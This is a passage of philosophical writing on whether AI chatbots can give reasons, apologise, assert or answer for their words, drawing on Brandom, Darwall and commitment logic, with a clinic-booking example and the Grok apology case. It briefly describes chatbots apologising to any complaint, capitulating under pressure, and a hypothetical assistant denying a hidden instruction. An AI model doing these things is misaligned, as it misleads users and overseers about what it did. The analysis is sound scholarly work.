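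So we can owe something to a creature that could never answer to us. Almotahari needs the reverse claim, that we would owe something to anything that treated us with discursive respect. A counterexample would be something that could respect us and answer to us but had no claims on us, and it is hard to find one. Companies come closest. The clinic can admit a mistake, explain it and pay compensation, and it has no feelings to hurt, but its patients still owe it honest information and notice when they can't attend. This example doesn't undermine mutual standing, but it casts doubt on the idea that such standing comes from being easily hurt.

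It seems plausible that the clinic is answerable only through its staff, who can feel slighted and can read Tuesday's entry. If all the staff left and the software kept sending replies, the clinic might still have debts, but the daughter would have nobody to reason with.

Step 2 of the argument requires only that whatever takes on a commitment can recognise another's standing, not that we owe it courtesy. Darwall would add that it needs the authority to hold itself to a demand, but a person's freedom to close a chat tab is little evidence of whether a language model has that authority.

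### Apologies from chatbots

For Darwall, apology is a natural expression of guilt. People who apologise make themselves answerable to the person they wronged, and so acknowledge that person's authority to make demands of them. Language models constantly produce apologies, so they seem to be doing something that, according to the argument, they can't do.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, give an example from Microsoft's Copilot. A user opened a new conversation by writing that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot had no way yet of knowing whether the complaint was true, but it replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was, then asked what the topic had been.

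Magnus and his two co-authors contrast rote apologies, like the recorded message a bank plays while you are on hold, with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology, including accepting responsibility, reaching the victim, feeling appropriate emotions and committing oneself to reform. He treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can lack some of these features and still be genuine. But Magnus and his co-authors think chatbots can offer only rote apologies.

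They argue that apologising does more than report a fact, and that it requires attitudes about oneself. A chatbot uses the word "I" because its training text is full of people using it, and repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give anyone first-person beliefs. This makes the word "I" poor evidence of such beliefs, but it doesn't rule out a model acquiring them in some other way, and they acknowledge that some philosophers think models already have states somewhat like beliefs.

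Their other argument is closer to Darwall's. An apology repairs a relationship only if each side recognises the other as a moral agent and the one who apologises can decide to change. A dog can't apologise to its owner, though the owner may find it meaningful to apologise to the dog. Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Even if a chatbot does better next time, that doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to improve. The clinic's assistant is a simple case of this problem, since writing "I'm sorry" doesn't change its weights.

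Some of this could change, since the examples come from 2023 and 2024. Magnus and colleagues expect that better chatbots might apologise only for real mistakes, match their tone to the harm, and credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors. Users could then learn something from an apology, as they would from a good warning light. But Magnus and colleagues maintain that even these chatbots would not be taking responsibility.

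### The Grok apology

In the first days of 2026, several news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for a serious wrong. Grok can post on Musk's social network X. On 1 January, a post from its account expressed deep regret for generating and sharing an image on 28 December of two young girls in sexualised clothing. The post called this "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter.

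The company had not written the post. *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*, a report from The Hill carried by NewsNation, noted that a user had asked for an apology. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* quoted the request for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened" and criticised Reuters, CNBC and other outlets for reporting that Grok had apologised. Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology". According to *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, Grok's reply seemed proudly contemptuous of any ethical or legal boundary Grok might have crossed.

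A speechwriter can draft both a victory speech and a concession speech for the same candidate without being insincere, because she isn't speaking for herself. It makes sense to read the two Grok posts the same way, as drafts that nobody had adopted. Belanger (2026), in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"*, reported another exchange that fits this reading less well. When a user mockingly told Grok to back down, it replied, "my apology stands". The first apology may have constrained what Grok said later. But developers also train chatbots to refuse abusive requests, and one refusal can't show which explanation is right.

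The heartfelt version also fails Darwall's test for a reason unrelated to how language models work. The girls and their parents had the best claim to an apology, but the post began "Dear Community" and was not addressed to them. The user who requested it also had no evident connection to the girls.

xAI itself said little at first. It answered journalists' requests for comment with "Legacy Media Lies", a reply that Fortune (2026) described as automated. X's Safety account said the platform removes illegal content, suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police. Musk said on 14 January that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* (2026). His statement did not address the post on Grok's account, because that post had described sexualised clothing.

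Meanwhile, X changed the product. On 8 January, it limited image generation to users who pay for certain features, and it later said it would stop people from prompting Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. According to a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The changes may have protected many people. But someone can take his foot off yours without admitting that you had any right to demand it, and X's announcement of new limits doesn't show whether it accepted that anyone had a right to demand them.

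By July, xAI was making demands of its own, and Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported that it had sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's images, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, described the company's long public response as much more serious in tone. The company may have come to accept that people were entitled to an answer, or it may have responded only to avoid being penalised.

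## What a speaker takes on by giving a reason

When Grok replied "my apology stands", it used the words of someone bound by an earlier statement. Whether it was bound depends on what binds a speaker to anything. Robert Brandom, whose work underlies step 1 of the argument, gave a detailed account of this in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. He treats conversation as a game in which each player keeps score of what everyone, including themselves, has said and still has a right to say, and giving a reason changes that score.

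The score records commitments and entitlements. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment to defend it, act on it or withdraw it. She has an entitlement to the claim as long as she can meet challenges to it. A receptionist who says that a patient is stable, but is only guessing, has the commitment without the entitlement.

In *An I without a You?*, Wanderer summarises how the score changes. A speaker who makes a claim is also committed to what follows from it. If the receptionist says the father is stable, she is committed to his not having got worse, even if that hasn't occurred to her. Similarly, if she is entitled to a claim, she is entitled to what follows from it. Some claims conflict, so being committed to one removes her entitlement to the other. If she is committed to "he has got worse since Tuesday", she isn't entitled to "he is stable", although she may go on saying both.

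What one player says also changes the other players' scores. Once the receptionist has said "stable", the daughter may repeat it to her father, and if he asks how she knows, she can refer him to the clinic. By making the claim, the receptionist gives the daughter the authority to repeat it and takes on the responsibility of showing that she had a right to make it if someone appropriately challenges it.

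Until then, the other players presume that she has that right, unless they already have a reason for doubt. Without this presumption, nobody could finish defending anything, because each defence is a new claim that would need a defence of its own. If challenged, the receptionist can support "stable" with another claim that it follows from, or defer to someone else, such as the doctor who examined the father. If she can do neither, she loses her entitlement and ought to retract the claim, which means openly withdrawing it so that it no longer binds her.

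### The score at the clinic

The table shows how the word "stable" figures in the daughter's conversation. It leaves open whether there is a speaker and, if so, who it is. The last three rows are alternative replies to her challenge.

| Move | What the speaker is committed to | Entitlement to "stable" | What the daughter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: "His condition is stable." | He is stable, and he has not got worse | Presumed | Repeat the claim on the speaker's authority |
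| Challenge: "His records show he has worsened since Tuesday." | The same | In question | Expect an answer |
| Defence: "A nurse has marked that entry as another patient's." | The same, plus the claim about the nurse | Restored, unless she challenges the new claim | Rely on "stable" again, or ask about the nurse |
| Retraction: "I withdraw that. He may not be stable." | The booking, but no longer "stable" | Given up | Ask what now supports the booking |
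| Evasion: "We take every patient's health seriously." | Still "stable", plus the claim about patients' health | Lost | Stop relying on "stable" and press for an answer |

The speaker has no right to say "stable" after either a retraction or an evasion, but only the retraction ends the duty to defend that claim. The evasive reply might be true and sound kinder than the retraction, so the daughter can't tell from how considerate a message sounds whether the speaker still has that duty.

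Her challenge is strong because the records belong to the clinic. If she had said only that her father looked worse, the speaker could have weighed her impression against the file. But a speaker who relied on the file to call him stable can't ignore the part of it about Tuesday.

There is no official scorer. If the manager knows about the nurse's correction and the daughter doesn't, they will keep different scores, and each may have to persuade the other.

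Brandom also allows for commitments to act. Wanderer gives the example of a pilot who says "I shall pull back on the yoke" and then does so without further reasoning. In this account, acknowledging the commitment normally leads to the action. If the assistant wrote "I'll move him to this afternoon" and didn't change the calendar, the daughter could add a commitment to its score, but she would have no sign that the assistant had acknowledged it.

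### How to make a discussion pointless

Logicians who study argument have tried to write exact rules for this kind of game. Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue*, built on the work of Charles Hamblin, who gave each participant a commitment store, a list of statements that grows or shrinks with each move. A commitment in this sense depends on what people have said and done, and Walton (1993) stresses in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that it is not a state of mind. So a receptionist who called the father stable can't remove that statement from her store by revealing that she never believed it.

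Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that people who disagree can reach agreement only if one of them gives up a claim or a doubt. Someone who never retracts anything, even when faced with excellent arguments, makes discussion pointless and is not a reasonable person to argue with.

The opposite fault is refusing to be held to any commitment. In an example of Krabbe's, you get someone to admit that a man is trustworthy, but when you conclude that you should both accept what he says, they reply that perhaps he isn't trustworthy after all. You can't build an argument if the other person withdraws each premise when you use it. Walton notes that in Hamblin's original game, a player could reply "No commitment" to every question without breaking a rule.

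The clinic's assistant could fail in either way. It might repeat "stable" no matter what the daughter wrote, or it might agree with her that her father should go first and then agree with the other patient's wife that her husband should. We would need experiments to find out how often language models do either.

Krabbe would let speakers retract a reason but attach a small penalty to doing so. Suppose the speaker gives two linked reasons why the other patient should have the slot: the father is stable, and stable patients can wait. If the speaker withdraws the claim that the father is stable, Krabbe's rule removes the whole argument from the store, including anything the speaker had said to support that claim. The speaker's position remains, now without support, so the daughter can demand a new argument for it. But she can't go on attacking the claim that stable patients can wait, because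 the speaker no longer relies on it.

Krabbe lets people retract a claim without justifying the retraction, since they are giving in. In one of the sample dialogues, Peter says the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter replies, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a successful discussion.

That seems right for skating, but appointments involve someone outside the conversation. If the assistant gave the slot to the father as soon as his daughter asked "why?", the other patient would lose it even though no one had offered a reason against his claim. This would be capitulation, which means giving up a claim because of pressure rather than a reason against it. Krabbe accepts that different kinds of dialogue need different rules. Walton describes one kind, the inquiry, in which participants try to establish their premises firmly enough that they won't have to retract them.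 A clinic's decision about who is sicker should probably be closer to an inquiry than to a chat about the weather.

Not every statement carries the same burden, either. Krabbe separates assertions, which speakers must defend on request, from concessions, which they only allow the other side to use. If the daughter asks, "You accept that he lives alone?" and the receptionist says yes, the daughter may build on that answer but can't demand proof of it. An agreeable chatbot could get through a long conversation mostly by making concessions. Still, anyone who offers a reason to support a decision is making an assertion in Krabbe's sense, so this distinction doesn't undermine step 1.

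People can also have commitments they have never stated, which Walton calls "dark-side" commitments. In his example, a man often lectures his wife about putting family before work, but when their daughter falls ill at day care, he wants to stay in a business meeting. His wife infers that he is more committed to his job than he admits. In some of the games Walton designed, if a player denies a hidden commitment, it is revealed and the opponent can use it.

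The text the clinic adds to each conversation could contain something similar. Suppose it tells the assistant to favour patients who have never missed an appointment, and the assistant denies having this preference. Under Walton's rule, the daughter could argue from that preference as if the assistant had admitted it, but somebody would first have to find the instruction. The commitment would presumably be the clinic's, since the clinic wrote the instruction.

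### Whether others can make a speaker committed

Treating something as committed isn't enough to make it committed. A commitment store is only a list, so the daughter could keep one for the assistant, writing "stable" on a sheet of paper and crossing it out if the assistant withdrew the claim. But she could also keep one for the leaflet in the waiting room. The leaflet couldn't answer any of her challenges, yet nobody would conclude that it had taken on commitments and then neglected them.

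Brandom defines undertaking a commitment as doing something that entitles others to attribute it to you, though others can attribute a commitment without being entitled to. He also thinks that people can undertake commitments without realising it. For example, a woman who waves to a friend at an auction may unknowingly bid for a wardrobe. But if the auctioneer mistook a curtain moving in a draught for a raised hand, there would be no bid. Part of the difference seems to be that the woman could have known the rules and can argue about the mistake afterwards.

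Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's ideas to argue that in any exchange between a person and a language model, the person does all the scorekeeping. The model supplies possible moves, but people decide whether those moves are correct and bear the consequences of acting on them. A move has no standing unless somebody takes it up. On this view, the daughter can judge that "stable" was false, but the falsehood isn't the assistant's mistake, because the assistant never committed itself to the claim.

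Fenoglio thinks that making models more capable would not give them standing, because standing is a position within a practice, not a capacity. Someone with standing can be challenged and sanctioned, and suffers the consequences when others withdraw her entitlements. No test of a model's abilities could show that it has standing, just as no test of legal knowledge could show that someone is a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system standing, but denies that a system could acquire it on its own.

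Unlike a judge, though, a speaker usually doesn't need to be appointed. It becomes appropriate to hold a child to what she says in large part because she grows better able to explain herself. If the same is true of AI systems, their abilities are relevant to whether they have standing, even if abilities don't settle the question.

Many users already hold chatbots to what they say, so if people confer standing by keeping score, Fenoglio has to explain why these users don't confer it. Fenoglio argues that assessment has to be reciprocal, and a model doesn't keep score of anyone. But keeping score looks like an ability, and a model might have it. Fenoglio could reply that nothing a model does counts as keeping score unless the model already has standing. That reply would make the argument circular, because the model's failure to keep score was supposed to explain why it lacks standing.

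Fenoglio also appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, as the philosopher Saul Kripke reconstructed it. On this account, no fact about an isolated individual determines what counts as applying a rule correctly. The standard comes from a shared practice, in which others can correct the individual. If so, an isolated person lacks that standard just as an isolated machine does. The argument gives a reason to think that speakers need a community, but it doesn't show that the community must be human.

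Suppose two clinics use software agents to arrange patient transfers. One agent writes that a bed is free, and the other sends a patient, who arrives to find it occupied. After that, the second agent asks for confirmation before relying on anything the first one writes. It seems to have stopped presuming that the first agent is entitled to its claims. Fenoglio holds that patterns like this count as norms only if people take them up at some stage. This claim is easier to believe when the clinics' staff read the messages than when they don't, and the argument about isolated individuals doesn't establish it.

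If Fenoglio is right, step 1 remains true of people, and step 4 follows almost directly, because a model that undertakes nothing can't give a reason in the sense of step 1. But the features listed in step 2 would need to change. If a model lacks only a position, an institution might be able to give it one without changing its weights.

### Keeping score of oneself

Brandom is an inferentialist, who explains what words mean by how people reason with them. Other inferentialists can object that scoring a model isn't enough to make it committed, because in Brandom's game everyone who has a score also keeps score, for themselves as well as for others. A participant must be able to recognize that it is bound by what it said.

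Early in his book, Brandom describes acknowledging a commitment as, in effect, attributing it to oneself, which suggests that attributing is the more basic idea. But he later writes that undertaking a commitment is more than attributing one, even to oneself. Wanderer thinks the later remark doesn't fit the rest of the book and at best reflects some recognition of how much Brandom's approach leaves out.

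An imaginary receptionist shows what might be missing. She keeps a notebook about everyone at her clinic, including herself. One entry records that she told a family the father was stable. She reads it with the same detachment as the entries about her colleagues. She can predict that the family will challenge her, but it doesn't occur to her to check the father's file. Her notes are accurate, but she hasn't taken responsibility for anything in them.

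A language model is always in something like her position, because it gets its earlier replies back as text. If it read "stable" and Tuesday's entry together, then corrected its claim and reconsidered the booking, it would be doing what acknowledgment leads people to do. As Wanderer reads Brandom, others can observe acknowledgment in what a speaker goes on to do. So Brandom's theory gives no reason to assume that what matters about acknowledgment is hidden inside the model, where no experiment could find it.

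Millson, in *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons*, argues that anyone who can assert things must also be able to ask questions. If so, the daughter could also look at whether the assistant asks her questions and uses her answers. If it asked who had recorded the change on Tuesday, and gave her claim more weight when she named a doctor, it would be behaving as if it kept score of her too, unlike a script that asked everybody the same question and ignored the answers.

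Habermas objected that Brandom's scorekeeper is like a member of the public who assesses what a speaker says, rather than someone the speaker addresses and who is expected to reply. According to Wanderer, Brandom accepted that description. Wanderer argues that the theory needs to account for "you" as well as "I".

This is a difficulty for step 1, because that step concerns the person who receives the reason. A stranger reading over the daughter's shoulder could keep the same score as she does. Brandom requires challenges to be appropriate, but he doesn't explain why the daughter should have a better right to make one than the stranger. Darwall suggests that people gain such rights by taking on a shared task. That could explain the difference, but step 1 would then depend on Darwall as well as Brandom.

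### Reading training as part of the game

Some philosophers think Brandom's theory fits language models rather well. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) mainly ask what gives a model's words their meaning. They discuss models that take in only text, whose only contact with the world is through people's words. If developers changed every "apples are red" in the training text to "apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to treat that as true. So they look for meaning in how the words relate to each other and in the model's interactions with people. When a model writes that something is true, they take it to be expressing a commitment within the conversation. They also interpret negative feedback during training as a kind of sanction, which helps establish what the model ought to say.

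If they are right, models undertake commitments and step 4 is false. Their approach also need not settle whether models have minds or intentions, because Brandom explains the content of claims through norms. But they describe a model's commitment as an internal state, while Brandom and Walton treat commitments as public. The daughter could know exactly what state the network was in when it produced "stable" and still not know whether anyone had to defend the word.

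It is also unclear that feedback in training does what a challenge does. Arai and Tsugawa give the standard formula for training the network that scores replies. For a single pair of replies, it penalises the network by

L = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))),

where r₁ is its score for the reply that people preferred and r₂ is its score for the other. Suppose they preferred "stable as of Monday" to plain "stable". If the network gives both replies a score of 1, the penalty is 0.69. If it gives the preferred reply 3 and the other 1, the penalty falls to 0.13. Scores of −1 and −3 would also give 0.13, because only the gap matters.

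The comparison teaches the network which reply people liked more, and one reply would be preferred even if both were false. Brandom insists on distinguishing what speakers do from what they ought to do, and a preference between two false replies doesn't capture that distinction. The people who ranked replies also finished before the daughter wrote, so none of them assessed what the assistant told her.

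Arai and Tsugawa know that Brandom resists reducing norms to dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. They suggest that people inside a practice follow its norms, while an outside observer could describe the same behaviour as a set of dispositions. That may be true of people, but it is disputed whether language models are inside the practice at all, and an observer's description can't settle that. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models use concepts in reasoning, as Brandom requires of rational speakers. A further question is whether a model's outputs are even assertions, which depends partly on what the model has to lose.

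The argument therefore depends largely on what it means to "take on" a commitment in step 1. If it means doing something that entitles others to hold you to a claim, step 1 is very plausible, since even a receptionist who says "stable" while thinking about her lunch owes the daughter an answer. But then it is less obvious why step 2 should require the speaker to be able to recognise the daughter's standing or to have something to lose.

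Taking on a commitment could instead mean deliberately binding yourself. The conditions in step 2 would then be easier to defend, but step 1 would be false of the distracted receptionist, who didn't deliberately bind herself to anything. The argument fails if it relies on one meaning in step 1 and the other in step 2.

The argument's defenders can repair it by appealing to the receptionist's abilities. Others may hold her to "stable" because she can generally keep track of what she has said and correct it when someone gives her a reason, even if she wasn't paying attention this time. The woman at the auction can do this too, but the leaflet can't. This interpretation makes sense of both steps, but it commits them to the view that abilities matter, which Fenoglio denies. They would also have to show that the ability to keep track of claims and correct them depends on the other conditions in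 step 2, including that others can sanction the speaker.

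## Whether something with nothing to lose can be held to its word

If a receptionist keeps calling patients stable without checking, families will stop believing her. Doctors may start to bypass her, and the clinic may move her to a job where nobody relies on what she says. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that only something open to sanctions from those it deals with can assert anything.

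Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for making assertions. An asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means they serve partly to represent how things are. Other agents must also be able to sanction the asserter, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only been through its first stage of training fails the first requirement, since its outputs only have the function of continuing a text in a probable way. Once developers have tuned a model for accuracy, the word "stable" may well have the function of describing the father. But Butlin and Viebahn think that even a model like this can't be sanctioned.

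Sanction, in their view, has three conditions, which Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report as follows.

1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the tracking condition, because users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some may also meet the sensitivity condition, because people's judgments of credibility shape a model during tuning. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have any interests, so these chatbots fail the loss condition.

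The loss condition is meant to exclude cases like a thermometer with a feedback button. If enough people press the button to report a wrong reading, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track the thermometer's credibility and it responds to their feedback, but Butlin and Viebahn find it implausible that it asserts the temperature or that anyone could sanction it.

They may credit the assistant with too much sensitivity. The daughter had no part in tuning it, so if she stops believing it, that can affect it only for the rest of their conversation, unless someone later trains a model on that conversation.

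### Correction and punishment

Training on the daughter's complaint would make "stable" a less likely reply to a file like her father's. This is a correction, like recalibrating the thermometer, and it would work equally well on something that didn't care what happened to it. A sanction, by contrast, can influence a person before anyone imposes it, because she has a reason to avoid it.

Suppose that checking a file costs a receptionist c = 2 units of effort. An unchecked "stable" is wrong with probability q = 0.1, families discover a fraction d = 0.5 of the errors, and each discovery costs her L = 60 in lost trust. She does better by checking if

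q × d × L > c.

Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3, so she checks. If L were zero, the left side would be zero no matter how often families caught her, and their complaints would give her no selfish reason to look at the file.

A developer can get the same conduct without any threat of loss by training the model to consult the file every time. Having something to lose can also discourage honesty. If the receptionist later notices her mistake, she loses 60 by admitting it, but only 0.5 × 60 = 30 on average by keeping quiet. Unless families punish concealment more heavily than error, the stake that made her careful also gives her a reason to hide the mistake, a reason that a speaker with nothing to lose would not have.

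The daughter has one less reason to trust the assistant, because it would lose nothing by being careless. That affects how much she should believe what it says, but it doesn't obviously affect whether the assistant owes her an answer.

The loss condition also seems to exclude some people who make assertions. A receptionist who emigrates tomorrow may lose nothing if this family stops believing her, yet she still asserts that the father is stable, and she is at fault if she didn't look. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she cares about being believed in general, so she is the kind of speaker that others can sanction. That seems fair, but it makes her an asserter because of what she cares about, even when nobody can sanction her for this particular claim.

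In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) say that punishment, unlike rehabilitation, involves suffering. They think we can hold someone responsible only if we can conceive of her feeling remorse, and of ourselves feeling remorse for having blamed her unjustly. On their account, we distinguish remorse from irritation at the consequences by looking at people's faces and listening to their voices. They ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse, and conclude that no amount of behaviour could show that it did. So they think a machine cannot "stand behind" its words, which give nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for them.

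The daughter may know the receptionist only through emails, but she can still make sense of the receptionist's remorse because she has seen remorse in other people. She has no such background for a machine, which explains why she couldn't tell whether one was sorry. To show that the question of whether it is sorry makes no sense, Sparrow and Flenady also need a claim they draw from Wittgenstein, that the difference between real and apparent remorse is meaningless where nobody could ever judge it. Anyone who thinks that feelings can exist undetected will reject that claim. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that their diagnosis is controversial, but say their wider argument needs only the common view that machines are not moral agents.

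They also borrow an example from Brandom, in which a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit her to. They say the same of ChatGPT, which can write about red lights but cannot stop at one. This point is weaker now that many models operate software. If the clinic's assistant wrote that the father's case was urgent and then moved his booking, it would back up its words with an action.

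Gogoshin (2021) goes further and argues that reliably following moral norms is enough for responsible agency. Engineers could then make a responsible machine through feedback alone, without hurting anything. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, reject this. They compare being responsible to being a good mountain biker, which takes constant practice, rather than to being lactose intolerant, which takes none. Like McGeer, they think people keep up the skill by understanding why others object to what they do. A machine improves only because its designers, users and regulators understand those reasons. We could steer an asteroid away from Earth, so being steerable doesn't prove that something is responsible.

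But nobody can change an asteroid's course by giving it a reason. If the assistant changed its answer when the daughter gave it a good reason and kept its answer when she gave it a bad one, comparing it to an asteroid would be much less convincing. Vallor and Vierkant would say that the assistant still didn't understand her reason, but whether it did is the point in dispute.

### If a model had interests

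Butlin and Viebahn offer no full account of interests, but they suggest that to have interests a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its environment. Consciousness alone wouldn't satisfy the loss condition, because a conscious system might be indifferent to whether anyone believed it. Caring about something could be enough. If the assistant cared whether sick patients were seen quickly, it would be worse off once families stopped trusting it, because they would stop telling it which patients had got worse.

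It is hard to define caring in a way that excludes the thermometer, which also does things that keep its readings accurate. Fleig-Goldstein's test, whether a system finds new ways to pursue a goal when its constraints change, would exclude it. A model might pass the test, but it is unclear whether passing would show that anything was good or bad for the model.

If a model had interests, holding it to its word would also create duties towards it. Vallor and Vierkant point out that people who hold someone responsible owe that person some respect and must listen to the answer. Suppose the clinic shut the assistant down over the word "stable", when the fault lay with the booking software, which had loaded records only up to Monday. This would be unfair to an assistant with interests, much as sacking a receptionist over a file she never received would be unfair to her.

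The daughter cannot tell from her screen whether the assistant has interests. If it must have interests to assert anything, she may never know whether anyone told her that her father was stable or she only read some text.

### Partway to assertion

When asked what she did today, a toddler says "zoo!" Williams and Bayne doubt there is a clear answer to whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. They think the capacity to assert develops gradually, as walking does. They use "proto-assertion" for the stage at which a speaker has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. They suggest chatbots belong in this category too.

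Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots appear to switch between stating facts, asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. People worry when a chatbot makes something up and presents it as fact, but not when they have asked it for fiction. Chatbots also defend, explain and retract what they have written, though imperfectly. Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that models probably have states somewhat like beliefs. They found much weaker evidence that models could reason about other people's minds, but the studies they cite date from 2024 or earlier.

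Williams and Bayne accept that chatbots may fail the loss condition, and take this as further evidence that they are proto-asserters. Losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, yet a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur can learn from an adult's correction. A thermometer isn't a proto-asserter because it can't explain or defend its readings, and it lacks most of the other features too. If someone added those features, Williams and Bayne think we would become less sure that it wasn't one.

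Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts don't come in degrees, since nobody half promises or half bets. A promise does seem either to bind a child or not, but her ability to make promises could still develop gradually.

More seriously, strength in one feature may not make up for the lack of another. A toddler is weak in nearly all of them, and her parents answer for most of what she does. A current model may explain and defend its claims better than many adults while having nothing to lose. Williams and Bayne stress that toddlers and chatbots have different profiles. But to judge whether the assistant can answer for "stable", the daughter needs to know which features matter for that, and she can't learn this from the word "proto-asserter".

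The philosopher Neri Marsili argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force, or what makes an utterance an assertion, to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that language models assert things and that they don't. The verdict on "stable" could likewise vary across the theories that Williams and Bayne survey.

| What assertion requires | Does the assistant's "stable" qualify? |
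|---|---|
| The utterance has the function of informing people | Probably, if developers tuned the model for accuracy |
| The speaker is able to believe or disbelieve what it says | Perhaps in part, if models have belief-like states |
| The speaker intends the hearer to believe it, partly by recognising that intention | Doubtful |
| Others can sanction the speaker | No, according to Butlin and Viebahn |

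The row the daughter should care about could then depend on her purpose. She can complain that the assistant misinformed her simply because its function is to inform people. If she wants to blame it, whether it can be sanctioned becomes relevant. Step 1 of the argument needs a conception based on commitment, but Brandom explains commitment in terms of a duty to defend or withdraw a claim, and someone could have that duty without suffering when others find the claim false.

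### Playing along

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning. According to most theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker intends to communicate or follows the conventions of a language, and Mallory thinks the chatbots of the time did neither. Yet people learn things from chatbots. Mallory explains this by proposing that users take part in a kind of make-believe in which a character is talking to them.

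Mallory treats a chatbot's text as a prop, like one in a play. An actor playing Brutus can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience accepts it as a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he worried that such programs caused delusions. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

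People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. If you imagine Italy as a boot and I tell you that Crotone is on the arch, you will know roughly where to find it. Similarly, a user who pretends that Siri is telling her when a film starts can arrive on time.

Other philosophers disagree about whether the words have literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't, because models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view, that the rules of English give a chatbot's sentences their content. On that view, the daughter can say that "stable" in the clinic's reply was false, or at least unsupported, without having to enter a fiction.

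Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats chatbots as more convincing props than pocket calculators, but no closer to being real speakers. They think the belief-like states inside models are a real difference between the two. Mallory does allow that future systems might have intentions and follow conventions.

Fictionalism gives a clear meaning to step 4, the claim that a model states reasons without giving them. When Grok wrote "my apology stands", a character stood by its apology within the fiction, and nobody outside the fiction was bound. But the father lost a real appointment. His daughter wrote in to find out why, and may have thought she was writing to a member of staff. Mallory accepts that people who believe this are mistaken, not pretending. Even if she knew she was dealing with software, the clinic could hardly dismiss "stable" as part of a story while relying on the same exchange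 to run its calendar.

### Unequal vulnerability

In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in The Atlantic, MIT researcher Deb Roy (2026) warns that people who hear this kind of speech are learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". In a passage featured by MIT CCC, Roy writes that speech has been separated from consequence for the first time, because AI systems offer advice, apologies and promises while "bearing no vulnerability for what they say".

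"For the first time" seems too strong, because people have long sent anonymous letters, and large organisations have long sent replies that no individual would defend. Roy's claim about people's habits is harder to assess. A family that got used to unreliable replies from the clinic might accept them from everyone, or might insist on speaking to a person.

Vallor and Vierkant also see vulnerability as the central problem, but they think it concerns the people around the machine as well as the machine. Since Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004, philosophers have usually blamed it on a lack of knowledge or control. Vallor and Vierkant call this a red herring. People often don't know why they acted as they did and make up reasons when asked, yet we still hold them responsible. Some experiments suggest that cues people don't notice can affect their choices, though Vallor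 and Vierkant note that researchers dispute how well these findings replicate.

They compare three versions of a medical error that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one, a clinician misses the right diagnosis and can't say why, even afterwards. Everyone still knows that she must answer for it, and the patient's distress may make her more careful in future. In another, the patient uploads test results and an automated system returns the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional checks samples of the system's work, but she is part of a large team, and none of them has met the patient. It is unclear who should face the patient, or whether anyone on the team would think it was their job.

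In the last version, the medic who receives the system's diagnosis also invented and built the system, and she alone deploys it. She may have no idea why it went wrong, but she is clearly the one who must answer for it. Since her ignorance doesn't change that, the trouble in the large team must come from something other than ignorance.

It is less clear that the something else is vulnerability. Suppose the inventor is rich, fully insured and shameless, so that the patient's anger can't hurt her. She must still answer, because the patient trusted her and she alone put the system to use. Her role seems to make her answerable, while vulnerability affects whether demanding an answer will do any good. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that the practice of demanding answers would collapse if nobody were vulnerable to blame. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that every answerable party must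 be vulnerable.

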